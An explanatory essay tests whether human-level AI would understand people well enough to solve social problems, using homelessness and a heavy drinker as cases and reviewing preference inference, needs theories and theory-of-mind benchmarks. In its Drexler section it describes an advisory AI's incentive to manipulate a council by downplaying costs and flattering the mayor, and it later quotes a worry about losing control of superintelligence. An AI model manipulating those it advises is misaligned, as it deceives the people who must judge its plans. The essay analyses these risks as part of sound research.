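# Would human-level AI understand people well enough to solve social problems?

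## The claim and the five premises it needs

Many people who build or write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to help with problems that governments and charities have long failed to solve, such as poverty, mental illness and war. One argument for this is that a system as capable as a person would understand what people need, and that with this understanding it could work out how to provide it. The argument is older than ChatGPT, and the heads of several AI companies now make some form of it.

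Homelessness in a single city is a good case for testing the claim. Suppose a city council uses an AI system as an adviser, and the system is extremely good at predicting people. It can predict who among those sleeping outside would take a room in a shared building, what the housing director will sign, and how each voter will react to a new shelter on their street. Other things must also be true before fewer people sleep outside.

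The claim that human-level AI would understand people well enough to solve a social problem such as homelessness needs five premises. First, the AI's predictions must cover what people need as well as what they would choose, because a man who turns down a shelter bed in January may still freeze. Second, the AI must use its predictions for his benefit. A mayor could use the same forecasts to find out which camps the police can clear without bad press. Third, somebody must settle on a plan that treats everyone acceptably, including neighbours who want the shelter built elsewhere, and landlords and tenants, who want opposite things from rents. Fourth, the plan must add something new, which it may not do if the city's staff have had a good plan for ten years but no money for it. Fifth, the council has to pass the plan, landlords have to sign leases, and people have to leave their tents and move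 in.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. A human-level system would represent human needs at least as accurately as capable people do (the model premise).
2. The system would use that knowledge for people's benefit (the motive premise).
3. The conflicting needs of many people can be turned into a goal that the system can pursue acceptably (the common-goal premise).
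4. A shortage of understanding or intelligence is what mainly keeps social problems unsolved (the bottleneck premise).
5. People and institutions would accept the system's solutions and carry them out (the uptake premise).
6. So human-level systems would solve broad social problems.

The short version of the argument jumps from step 1 to step 6, but each step in between can fail on its own. A person can therefore find every step likely and still have good reason to think the conclusion is unlikely. Suppose someone gives the first premise an 80% chance of being true, and each later premise an 80% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The 80% is invented for illustration, so the result is not a forecast.

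### Would solve, or could reduce

Step 6 is the strong version of the claim, that human-level systems *would solve* broad social problems. The weak version is that they *could reduce* those problems substantially under good conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes only the weak claim, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the potential to "help solve some of humanity's most pressing problems".

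ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, has promoted the "Kozma Test", under which nobody may declare that true AGI exists until an AI system has ended poverty. Ending poverty is a fine ambition, but it is an odd way to define AGI, because a system could outdo every economist alive and still fail the test if a parliament voted its plan down. The test also makes the strong version of the claim true by definition, since any system that left poverty in place would not count as AGI. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a more capable machine will end poverty.

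Evidence for the weak version is much easier to get, but it does not establish the strong version. Suppose the city's adviser starts by matching people to flats that already stand empty, which cuts the average wait from ninety days to thirty and reduces homelessness. That would be good evidence that such systems can help. But the council had already chosen the goal, the agencies involved had volunteered, the flats were available, and slow matching was a bottleneck that better information could clear. We would learn almost nothing from this pilot about what the adviser would achieve in a city that has no empty flats and whose last council lost an election over trying to build some.

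Evidence for the strong version would have to come from places like that second city, where nobody had arranged the good conditions beforehand. The difference also helps the optimist's case, because a system that never ended homelessness anywhere could still get many people indoors.

### What the terms mean

Human-level AI means a system that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person. For example, such a system might do the desk work of a social worker, a budget analyst and a planning lawyer, each about as well as someone a city would be glad to hire. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

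*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) disputes that such a bar exists. It argues that people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, and calls the phrase a sociological comparison. Burnell and colleagues propose a reference point that is still a choice but is stated openly, namely adults who have finished secondary school. They would test a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition (interpreting social information and responding appropriately to it), give the same tasks to a representative sample of these adults, and report what share of them the system outperforms on each faculty.

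Under their scheme, a system that scored just above the median on social cognition would read people about as well as an ordinary adult does. This is awkward for the argument because the world already has billions of ordinary adults. Anyone who expects human-level AI to end homelessness has to explain what it would add, such as speed, cheap copies, or knowledge of every published housing study. Company leaders tend to avoid this difficulty by talking about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. Their promises about superintelligence don't automatically apply to a system that only matches people.

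Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, including how far it acts in line with human values. They leave tendencies to other tests, so a top score on all ten faculties would support the model premise but leave the motive premise open.

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or to live well, whether or not they ask for it. A preference is what a person would choose or says they want. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin but may prefer to skip a dose and spend the money on rent. Needs and preferences are often hard to separate. The man who refuses the shelter prefers his tent, and he needs to stay warm. If he refuses because the shelter won't admit his dog, his preference may also reflect a need for company that the city has overlooked.

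A social problem, such as homelessness or armed conflict, is a harm to many people whose remedy requires many people or institutions to act. An unproved theorem is not a social problem, because mathematicians can settle whether a proof is right without needing other institutions to act. For example, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpoge, announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is widely considered the hardest open problem in mathematics.

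### How capable the systems are now

By late 2026, the raw capability that the argument requires is no longer far-fetched. The evaluation group METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the human testers took. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes METR's original chart as showing that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

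Training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A homelessness plan is more like these tasks than like writing code, because no program can mark it right or wrong and its results take years to come in. Burnell and colleagues also see large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, the faculty that matters most to the model premise.

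### Who has made the claim, and how much of it

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that a machine capable enough to be dangerous could also learn human values, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a design based on a related idea. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task, instead of one machine with goals of its own. Predictive models of human approval and disapproval would guide those services. Drexler credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the observation that almost everything ever written concerns people doing things and other people having opinions about it. A learning system could therefore train on news, novels, court records, advice columns and sitcoms. Members of the public could then try to fool it with difficult cases, and developers could retrain it on the ones it got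 wrong.

A system drafting a housing plan would use such a model to check its options. It would drop options with side effects that people would predictably hate, and include by default the features that people nearly always want. If the model predicted that people would care about an effect but couldn't predict whether they would approve, the system would ask a person.

Drexler noted that predicting whether people will approve of an event is different from predicting the event, so a plan can pass the check and still go wrong in a way that nobody foresaw. He also thought that the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Housing policy is surely such a task. Drexler therefore asserted the model premise and gave a warning about the common-goal premise. His proposal doesn't use the bottleneck premise, since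 it aims to make AI services safe and useful rather than to end any particular social problem.

Drexler also saw that a system that gives advice can have an incentive to manipulate the people it advises. Let *p* be the chance that the council accepts the system's plan. The expected result is *p* times the result if the council accepts, plus (1 − *p*) times the result if it refuses. When the plan beats doing nothing, a system that maximises this whole sum gains from raising *p*, so it gains from playing down the costs and flattering the mayor. Drexler proposed that developers optimise the advice only for the result *if the council accepts it*. Then *p* drops out of the calculation, and the system gains nothing from manipulation. But it also has no incentive to win the council over, so the uptake premise has to hold for some other reason. Drexler still expected trouble, because developers who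 compete for customers may end up selling the most seductive advice.

After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler revisited the report and wrote that the approval models had arrived in the form of language models. He argued that a system that at least tries to serve people can consult one and see that making everybody happy by forced brain surgery is not an acceptable goal. This seems right, but it assumes the motive premise, that the system at least tries to serve people, and access to an approval model does not give a system that motive.

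Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, states the bottleneck premise more openly than most. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress" and expects that with plenty of both, people can in theory have anything else. He adds "good governance" in brackets, but for homelessness, governance may be most of the problem. He is confident about uptake because he thinks people can adapt to almost anything.

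Altman puts the motive premise first on his list of things to solve, as the task of getting AI systems to act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He assumes that such a collective want exists. His example of failure is the social media feed, whose excellent model of people's short-term preferences makes it possible to keep them scrolling against their long-term ones.

Some forecasts of the same kind barely depend on AI understanding people. Elon Musk's is chiefly about production, whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) names mental health, poverty and peace among the areas where AI could do the most good. At a White House event in September 2026, Musk predicted that superintelligence and humanoid robots would raise living standards around the world, as Hilotin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*. A robot can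 build a house without any model of the family that will live in it, but someone still has to decide which family gets the house and where it may stand. Musk's forecast can therefore do without the first premise, but it still needs the third and the fifth.

Meta makes the most direct promise of a machine that understands people. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement from July 2025, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the most useful AI would be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals" and helps people reach them, partly through glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. His longer essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works day and night on their health, relationships, career and finances. Zuckerberg's own agent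 monitors his sleep, gives him feedback on his training and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter.

This asserts the model premise for one person at a time, and mostly for goals, which are closer to preferences than to needs. Zuckerberg meets the motive premise by defining alignment, for Meta, as helping each person achieve their own goals and not the company's. He then argues that people will refuse to adopt agents they cannot trust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the industry will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This argument is weak, because billions of people use social media feeds that, by Altman's account, work against them. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test* describes critics with a similar worry, who see the intimate agent as a way for a company with a poor record on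 privacy to harvest data and create dependence. Others complained that the essay gave few specifics.

Zuckerberg rejects the common-goal premise for any single system because he thinks no one machine could be benevolent to everybody. He relies instead on competition between many agents. He asks readers to imagine that everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, and he expects justice to be fairer and quicker as a result. In the city, both the people in tents and the homeowners who want the shelter moved would have superb lawyers. The hearing might well be fairer, but whether anyone gets housed would still depend on who wins it and whether there is money to build.

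The essay gives less support for the last two premises. Zuckerberg expects an enormous amount of useful invention, which suggests he thinks a lack of ideas holds people back. But he also wants regulators to change how they test and approve new drugs so that they can keep up, which implies that institutions can hold people back too. Free versions of the agent would help people adopt it, but a council that uses AI every day can still vote against a shelter.

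Three months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much less sure of the motive premise. In a November 2026 post that Giella quotes, Wang wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Like Zuckerberg, he wants a future in which people have more agency, but he does not think the industry's default path leads there.

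## What it means to understand a human need

How plausible the model premise is depends on what counts as understanding someone. Take a man who drinks two litres of strong cider every evening. A system that understands him might be able to do any of four things:

1. predict what he will do (buy another bottle tonight);
2. predict what he would do if his circumstances or the law changed (if cider doubled in price, for example);
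3. identify the need behind the choice (what the cider does for him, and what he must have to avoid serious harm);
4. know what he would endorse after reflection (how he would want to live if he were sober, well informed and had time to think).

Each of these is usually harder than the one before, but not always. His doctor can know that he needs to drink less without having any idea what he would do if the price went up.

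### Predicting the next bottle

Predicting how the man will spend his evenings takes almost no understanding of him. If he bought cider on 350 of the past 365 days, the rule "he will buy cider today" is right about 96% of the time, even though it contains nothing about craving, loneliness or habit. A better system might also get some of the other fifteen days right, perhaps by learning that he visits his sister at Christmas.

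Records like these cover only situations he has already been in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, makes this point about any system that learns preferences from behaviour. People rarely face emergencies, so there is little behaviour to learn from in the situations where a mistake may matter most.

### Predicting what he would do under a new policy

Economists ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s. They had built large statistical models of national economies and were using them to advise governments. A typical model predicted the next period's economy from the current one, the policy in force, random shocks, and a set of fixed numbers, θ, that described how people behave, such as the share of any extra income they spend. The economists estimated θ from past data. To predict a new policy's effects, they changed the policy in the model, kept θ the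 same, and ran the model again.

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this procedure is invalid. θ summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, so it changes θ too. Lucas agreed that the models were good at short-term forecasts, but argued that this success gave no reason to trust them when comparing policies.

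One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had treated the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas considered a case in which the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one. With capital costing 14% a year and equipment wearing out at 15% a year, switching the credit on raised investment by about 4.5 times as much as the old method predicted. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller in a more realistic model, where firms take longer to adjust.

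The drinker's shopping records can mislead in the same way. Suppose he buys twice as much cider whenever the shop has it on offer. He may only be stocking up, but a system might infer that he is very sensitive to price and that a permanent price rise would cut his drinking sharply.

Scotland has tried the permanent price rise. In May 2018 it banned the sale of alcohol for less than 50p a unit (10 ml of pure alcohol), so two litres of 7.5% cider had to cost at least £7.50. Evaluations suggest that the policy cut alcohol sales by 3.0% to 3.5% and deaths wholly attributable to alcohol by 13.4% (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026, *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*).

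It is much less clear how a heavily dependent drinker responded to the minimum price. Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people*, note that the modelling before the law came in had not directly examined dependent drinkers. They interviewed 706 people in alcohol treatment, some in Scotland and some in northern England, which had no minimum price. The share of the Scottish group who paid less than 50p a unit on average fell from 60.6% before the law to 6.3% a few months after it. Their drinking averaged 187.5 units a week before the law, 168.0 a few months after it, and 192.0 about a year later. Neither change differed significantly from what happened in England. Public Health Scotland found that some people had cut back on food and energy instead of alcohol, according to the BBC's *Minimum unit price not changing alcoholics'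 habits*.

The study by Buykx and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. They wanted 200 Scottish participants in each round, enough to detect a 20% fall in drinking, but got 170, 190 and 123. Holmes and colleagues think that dependent drinkers probably cut down, because deaths from alcohol dependence and alcohol-related liver disease fell quickly. So years after the change, researchers who specialise in this policy are still unsure how it affected men like the cider drinker. An AI system that could have predicted this effect beforehand would have been very useful, but perfectly predicting how he spent his evenings would not have shown that a system could also predict the policy's effect on him.

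Lucas's critique has limits. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that old estimates can still hold after a small enough policy change, because the public takes a long time to notice it. Lucas thought that economists could forecast the effects of stable rules that everyone understands. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". If he was right, a council that keeps its AI-designed plan secret makes the plan's results harder to predict.

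*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) acknowledges that a language model may have learned something deeper than habits, some representation of what it is to be human, that would keep its predictions humanlike in new settings. But it finds no reason to assume this, because a language model's behaviour in a new task need not be consistent with its behaviour in old ones. An economic theory's predictions, by contrast, are constrained by its internal logic. Only tests in new situations can show whether a model's predictions stay humanlike.

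### Working out what he wants

Suppose a system could pass all such tests. It still wouldn't follow that it knew what the man wants, let alone what he needs.

The standard technique for inferring goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns which actions earn the highest score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and infers the reward function that would explain them.

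To infer people's goals from their actions, an AI needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes. In the usual formula, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × the value of the choice). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more reliably.

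The drinker's ratio of drinking days to dry days is 350 to 15, so β times the value gap between drinking and not drinking must equal ln(350/15), or about 3.15. If β is 1, he values drinking 3.15 points more than staying dry. If he is more erratic and β is 0.1, the gap is 31.5 points. If β is −1, meaning he reliably picks what he likes less, the gap is −3.15 and he would rather not drink. The shopping records don't rule out this last case, so researchers exclude it by assuming that β is positive.

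Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", the decision procedure that turns goals into actions, with all its biases and weaknesses. They then assumed that the AI system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that it has nothing more to learn by watching. Even so, *any* reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Here are five pairs that all produce a man who drinks every evening:

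| What he wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| To drink | He picks what he likes best | Cheaper cider |
| To stop drinking | Craving beats his resolve every evening | Treatment |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine | Nothing, since no outcome matters to him |
| To do exactly what he already does | He picks what he wants most at each moment | Leaving him alone |
| To avoid drinking | He picks what he likes least | Taking the cider away |

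Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do, would probably favour the "fixed routine" pair over the treatment pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also tested this approach, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. The "fixed routine" pair contains almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest. The treatment pair seems to need a lot more, such as how strong the craving is and why his resolve holds at noon and fails at six.

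Simplicity does no better at separating a goal from its opposite. The last row of the table is the first row with a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. A system that relied on simplicity would have little basis for deciding whether to bring the man cider or take it away.

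Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. A brain with real cravings, however complicated, might be the shortest way to generate what a real drinker does. But even then, the problem of the two minus signs would remain.

### Why people can usually tell

In practice, the man's sister has no trouble telling that he wants to stop, because he told her so, poured a bottle down the sink on Sunday and asked the shopkeeper not to serve him. People make judgments like hers all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone.

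Speech is the most obvious help, but it isn't decisive by itself. What the man tells his sister is one more piece of behaviour, and he may be saying it to please her. People's reports of their own values also change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. She can still learn from his words because she assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

Biological evidence narrows the possible explanations further. If the man shakes and sweats when he misses a drink, a doctor can suspect dependence on evidence that his shopping records could never supply. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. She makes the same call either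 way, but her reasoning is different, and anyone who could read it could tell which goal she has. Reading it correctly is the difficult part, because the parts of a human brain aren't labelled to show which ones estimate the cards.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) suggest that a machine could assume people make reasonably good use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. On this view, a system should give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, so the man's call to a clinic on Sunday morning would count for more than his trip to the shop at six. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the ambiguity that favouring simple explanations cannot resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and expected them to be extremely difficult to apply.

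The sister has no more access to the man's goals than a machine has, so she relies on assumptions that appear throughout what people write about one another. A system that learns from that writing could learn those assumptions too, and the model premise requires only that it do as well as she does. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a system that predicts the man perfectly may not know what he wants.

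### From wants to needs

Even a correct account of the man's goals would not establish what he needs. To identify needs, a system must use some concept of need, and theorists disagree about what a need is.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed the best-known list of human needs in 1943. He ranked them from food and other bodily needs, through safety, love and esteem, up to self-actualisation (becoming what one is capable of being), and thought that the lower ones generally take priority until people have largely met them. Later evidence supports the list better than the ranking. In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) used survey data from 123 countries and found that people whose needs were met tended to report better lives. But friendship and respect were associated with well-being largely regardless of whether people had met their basic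 needs. These findings give a council little reason to delay addressing the drinker's loneliness until it has dealt with his rent, as it would if it followed the ranking strictly.

In Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, people have three psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence, and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed about a thousand young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who had more of each reported higher well-being, and this did not depend on how much they said they wanted that need met. This is evidence that people's needs can differ from their preferences. But the survey relied on people's own reports at one point in time, so it can't show that meeting the needs caused the well-being.

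In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough rely more on logic than on surveys. They argue that people can pursue any goal only if they are healthy enough to act and able to make informed choices. They therefore treat physical health and autonomy as basic needs for everyone, and list further requirements such as food, housing, close relationships and economic security. The ways of meeting these needs can differ between cultures. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) likewise defines needs by the conditions for a person's well-being, and bases his proposals for aligning AI on them.

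The drinker's company is important under all three theories, so a system using any of them would have reason to consider more than his drinking. The theories could still lead to different recommendations. If he meets his only friends in the pub, a plan that keeps him out of it protects his health but damages his relationships. Forcing the plan on him would also reduce his autonomy. None of the theories includes a way to weigh health, relationships and autonomy against one another.

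### When people learn to want little

A system that avoids these disputes by giving people what they ask for will fail some of the people who need help most. In a passage Gabriel quotes, the economist Amartya Sen observed that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone luckier. Philosophers call wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not think of themselves as malnourished and did not protest.

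The drinker may have adapted in the same way. After ten years in a damp room with few visitors, he might say he wants only a heater that works and a cheaper bottle. A system could deliver both, record a satisfied user, and leave him ill and alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough to align AI with human values, partly for this reason. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current methods for training language models on human preferences still treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

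The idea of adaptive preferences is also easy to abuse. An official who dislikes how someone lives can always say that the person has just got used to it. A partial safeguard is to improve the person's options and information first, then see whether he wants something different. The women in Nussbaum's example did begin to ask for more once they had learned about their situation. If the drinker gets a dry flat and some company and still wants his cider, the case for calling his preference adaptive is weaker.

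### What he would endorse after reflection

A system could respect the man's own judgment without deferring to his worst moments by asking what he would want if he were rational and informed. Gabriel finds that this removes mistakes of fact and reasoning but not harmful aims, since a fully informed person can still want to hurt himself or others. It also moves the system further from anything it can observe, because the perfectly informed version of the drinker doesn't exist.

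After reading his liver results and thinking it over for a month, a man might surprise his doctor by deciding to give up drinking at home but keep two pints on Fridays, because that is when he sees his friends. Correctly identifying his need for better health would not have been enough for an AI system to predict this decision.

People may not always have settled what they want. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, points out that people's goals often conflict, and asks how a computer could work out what we want when we don't know ourselves. For example, she wants to write her column but can't stop scrolling. That case seems manageable, because she knows which one she endorses. It is harder when two goods are so different that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. The drinker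 may have such a gap between his health and his Fridays until he makes up his mind.

How the drinker reflects can also change his conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people judged which choices in a puzzle about risk were rational. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. The drinker might reach a different conclusion if he reflects with his sister than if he reflects with his friends, and an AI system that guides his reflection could influence where he ends up. Proposals to idealise the values of humanity as a whole have the same problem.

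### Strong and weak alignment

A system can also give the right answer without understanding any of this, which Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) call weak alignment in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*. Their example is privacy, which a system can often protect this way because a programmer can list the kinds of data it must not disclose. Dignity is much harder to protect, because nobody can list in advance all the situations that violate it.

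For Khamassi and colleagues, strong alignment requires a system to understand what human values are, reason about people's intentions, and represent the causal effects of actions. They don't require it to be conscious or to think as humans do. The chatbots they tried in 2023 and 2024, which are now old, could explain dignity when asked about it but usually missed it when a scenario only implied it. Khamassi and colleagues also accept that a system with all three abilities could still be misaligned if it ranked values differently or intended harm.

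The difference could matter a great deal to the drinker. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to order alcohol for anyone whose medical record mentions dependence. This rule usually seems caring. But then the drinker decides to stop on his own and asks the assistant to replace his cider with soft drinks for the weekend, and it complies. Sudden withdrawal after years of heavy drinking can cause seizures, which can be fatal. An assistant that understood what he was trying to do, and what stopping overnight might do to his body, would urge him to call a doctor first.

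## How well AI systems model people today

Researchers have tested how well AI systems model people mainly by checking whether the systems can work out what people believe, feel or will choose. They have done much less to test whether a system can identify what a particular person needs or would endorse after reflection.

### What other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In a classic test, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what she thinks is inside. The right answer is chocolate, which requires the test-taker to set aside their own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn.

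Michal Kosinski gave a series of language models 40 tasks of this kind, known as false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant wrote the tasks specially so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

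But Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed that small changes to the story could undo this kind of success in the models of the time. If the bag is transparent, the woman can see the popcorn, so a model that still answers "chocolate" has probably just recognised a familiar type of story. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, traced many of the errors to missing common sense. The models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it.

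*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it was bad at spotting a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it had made the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. *ToMBench* (2024) covered more abilities, and GPT-4 scored about 75% on it, compared with about 86% for people.

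All of these models are now obsolete, and newer ones score close to the maximum on the older tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on the established types of question clustered around 90% to 100%. The best models, such as GPT-5.1, scored above 80% overall. But the models did poorly at working out what someone else can see or hear from where they are, with a median score of about 20%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and this may have lowered their scores.

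These tests measure a step towards predicting what people will do, since what someone believes affects how they act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a system can predict the effect of a change. Models had to plan a series of moves that would leave a character with a certain belief, such as the false belief that Ava is in the break room. They could send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but they couldn't persuade characters by talking to them. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although people's results varied less from one setting to another. The characters were much easier to predict than real people, because they acted only when the model directed them and never missed or doubted what happened in front of them.

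Some researchers doubt that high scores show a real theory of mind. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want tests that rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations, as researchers try to do with animals. The distinction matters for the model premise only if the simpler mechanism would fail in situations that the tests don't cover.

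### What they feel, and what would help

Tests of emotional intelligence come somewhat closer to measuring how well models understand people's needs. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies, who were mostly university students.

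Two of the tests ask what a character feels. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for how Alfonso feels are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The other three tests ask what the character, or the person taking the test, should do or think, so they touch on what would help someone. In one of these questions, a colleague tells you he has lost his job and starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. You could listen until he calms down and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and take him for coffee.

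I expect sensible people to disagree about the crying colleague, but the test has one correct answer, which its designers derived from a theory of conflict management.

A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with experts about fictional people. The stories supply every relevant fact, whereas in real life someone who wanted to help the cider drinker would first have to discover that he was lonely. Nobody finds out whether the chosen action helped, either.

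The models may have seen some of the questions before, because the item lists for several of the tests are online. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests, and people found the new versions about as hard as the originals. This is some evidence that the model had done more than memorize the answers.

### Centaur and choices in the laboratory

Other researchers train models directly on records of what people chose. The best-known of these models is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made it by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Many of the experiments are simple games. In one common type, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and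 learns which pays better.

Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, psychologists' specialised models for particular tasks scored 0.56, and plain Llama scored 0.58. Centaur's score means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur's lead is modest, but it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

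These results concern the simplest level of understanding, predicting what someone will do next. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another offered three slot machines where the closest training experiments had two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover. Centaur beat plain Llama each time. These tests provide evidence about changed circumstances, but replacing spaceships with carpets is a much smaller change than introducing a new minimum price for alcohol.

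Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that Centaur was much worse at producing a whole series of choices by itself than at predicting individual choices. In one of their games, the better slot machine becomes the worse one halfway through. The rule that a player will repeat his last choice predicts a typical player quite well, because it is wrong only around the time he changes machines. But a simulated player who follows that rule never changes machines. Centaur predicted individual choices well in this game, yet some of its simulated players kept using the worse machine to the end. Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

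The two teams disagree about one of the games. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more turns left.

Another criticism is that Centaur may ignore what the experiment is about. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always choose J. A model that followed it would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. Even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of past choices, Centaur outperformed the specialised models on two. Its predictions got worse each time, so it was using some of the missing information. Burr, a commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can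 AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks that four tasks cannot refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

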